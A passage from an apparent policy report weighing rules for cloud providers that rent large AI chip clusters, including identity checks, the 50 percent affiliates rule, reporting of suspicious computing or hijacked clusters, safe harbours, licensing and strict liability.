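Disclosure also reduces privacy. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that broad identity checks would threaten free speech online. CCIA worried that foreign governments might demand the records or copy the rules to find journalists and dissidents. ITIF added that hackers would target providers' copies of identity documents. In 2022, the European Union's highest court struck down unrestricted public access to registers of company owners on privacy and data protection grounds.

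Limiting ownership checks to customers who rent hundreds of AI chips would meet much of this objection, because a dissident who runs a website does not need that many. A rule that covers only foreign customers would be harder to limit, as CCIA and ITIF both pointed out, because a provider has to check everyone to find out who is foreign.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

Even an accurate record of ownership has limited use if a restricted company's subsidiaries are free to trade. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with the affiliates rule. It extended the restrictions on Entity List companies, and on some other listed parties, to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more of them. If two listed companies owned 30 and 25 percent of a reseller, the rule would cover the reseller because their combined stake is 55 percent.

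BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China. During the suspension, the government generally has to list subsidiaries by name, as it did with Megaspeed's related companies.

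If the rule returns, it will matter most for resellers that buy chips. A listed company could no longer avoid the restrictions by setting up a majority-owned subsidiary to place the order. It could still use a company owned on paper by someone else, or keep its share at 49 percent and control the business through loans and contracts. Exporters would also have to do more research into ownership, which is easier for NVIDIA than for a small server builder.

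### Reports of suspicious computing

American banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. The closest equivalent for computing was the 2024 proposal's duty to report large foreign training runs, which never took effect.

ITIF argued that banks are a poor model because they can see what a payment is, while a cloud company generally cannot see its customers' programs or data. It added that sensible thresholds are harder to set for computing, and that evaders could stay just below them. Banks have legal protection when they file these reports, but cloud companies would not. ITIF also thought the reports might conflict with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts what providers can tell the government about their customers.

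Congress could solve the legal problems by requiring a narrow report and protecting companies that file it honestly. Operators' lack of access to customers' programs would matter less if the report covered the size and timing of a job and the customer's explanation. An operator could report that a company with six employees was running 1,000 H100s around the clock and refused to describe its business. Such a report would not prove wrongdoing, and officials would need enough staff to investigate it. ITIF doubted that any agency was ready for this work.

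Sending reports to a public agency would also ease the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim identified, because competing providers would not have to show one another their customer lists. They would still need to warn each other quickly about an intruder moving between clouds. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged some exchanges of threat data, but ITIF reported in 2024 that companies remained unsure about the legal risks.

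### Prompt notice of hijacked clusters

A duty to report hijacked AI clusters would be simpler, because the victim and the provider usually both want the intruder gone. The European Union's NIS2 directive already requires cloud and data-center companies to give an early warning of a significant security incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. But a customer's stolen login may not count as significant under that law, and no country appears to have a specific rule for hijacked AI clusters.

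Such a rule could apply to any theft of more than 7,000 H100-hours, enough for about 10^22 FLOP. The university's intruder would reach that amount in 14 hours, while a thief using eight H100s would need more than five weeks.

The notice would often come too late to stop the thief. Voci cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. But notice within a day could still help other providers recognise the same methods. It would also alert officials that someone might have trained a model and copied it, and give them time to ask the provider to preserve its records.

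Voci warned that small companies may avoid looking for malicious activity because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Punishing account holders whenever they report a theft would make this worse. The university should therefore lose some protection if it conceals a theft, but not if it reports one promptly.

### Security standards and safe harbours

Security standards would give courts and regulators a benchmark for judging a company. NIS2 requires cloud companies to manage their security risks, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models from theft. Neither law sets detailed rules for renting out large AI clusters. A standard could require temporary credentials, a working spending limit and fresh approval for unusually large launches.

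Voci objected that small providers often cannot afford advanced protection or a separate compliance team, and proposed adjusting the rules to a provider's size and risk. Size should probably be measured by the number of AI chips. A company with twelve employees and 5,000 H100s can do much more damage than a web host with 500 employees and no AI chips.

A safe harbour would encourage companies to adopt a standard by protecting those that follow it from some penalties or lawsuits. Ohio has offered one since 2018 for certain lawsuits over data breaches. The 2024 proposal would have exempted providers from the customer-identification rules if they had an approved anti-abuse program. IST preferred to make these programs the normal route and wanted to pause the identification duty while providers set them up. It thought a joint program run by a group of providers might attract foreign members.

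The proposed exemption gave companies little certainty. CCIA complained that the government had no deadline for deciding on an exemption and could withdraw one at any time without notice or appeal. It expected many companies to choose ineffective identity checks as the safer investment. Voci asked for written reasons, a right of appeal and at least two years to set up identity checks after a decision on the exemption.

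A fair procedure would make a safe harbour more useful, but good security practice should not excuse a provider from every duty. A provider might protect its customers' logins well and still rent 1,000 chips to an obvious front company. In the university case, a safe harbour could protect the provider from a fine without letting it collect the whole $300,000.

### Licences for large providers

A government could require large providers to hold a licence to rent out computing power, and suspend it if they repeatedly failed to identify customers. China already requires cloud companies to hold telecommunications licences. The United States has no general licence for cloud companies, and its export licences cover the supply of chips.

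With licensing, the government would rely less on proving what a provider knew about each customer. A regulator could inspect how the reseller checked tenants before the reseller accepted the front. The regulator could also require a financial guarantee, so that the reseller could not escape liability by closing after a violation.

The cost would fall most heavily on new companies, and large providers might welcome rules that keep competitors out. A threshold of several thousand advanced chips would exempt most small providers, but also the reseller with 2,000. Suspension is also a problem because, if the operator in Malaysia lost its licence, hospitals and banks that rented from it might lose their computing power along with the front company.

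### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for a harm even if it did nothing wrong. US sanctions law and some export controls already allow civil fines without proof that a company knew it was breaking the rules, though the remote-access rule does not.

The argument for strict liability is that it stops companies from benefiting from ignorance. A company will check its customers as long as the checks cost less than the penalties they are likely to prevent. The government also does not have to prove what a manager suspected at the time.

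The penalty has to be large enough, though. Suppose the reseller makes a 20 percent profit on the front's $11 million, or $2.2 million. A fine of twice the contract's value, as in the 2024 proposal, would be $22 million. The reseller would then expect to lose money on the deal only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 10 percent. If the reseller had only $3 million to lose, that chance would have to be above 73 percent. A strict rule might therefore do little to deter a poorly funded reseller, unless the reseller had to carry insurance or the operator had to pay the rest of the fine.

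Making the operator pay would give it a strong reason to choose resellers carefully. But if it had to pay for every hidden user, however well someone had deceived it, it might refuse resellers altogether or turn away customers from whole countries. It might also avoid reporting its own mistakes.

Strict liability is easier to justify for duties that a company can always meet. The reseller cannot guarantee that its tenant is honest, but it can keep the tenant's ownership papers, payment records and login addresses, and hand them over when the law requires it. A fixed penalty for missing records would not require anyone to prove that the reseller knew about the Chinese developer.
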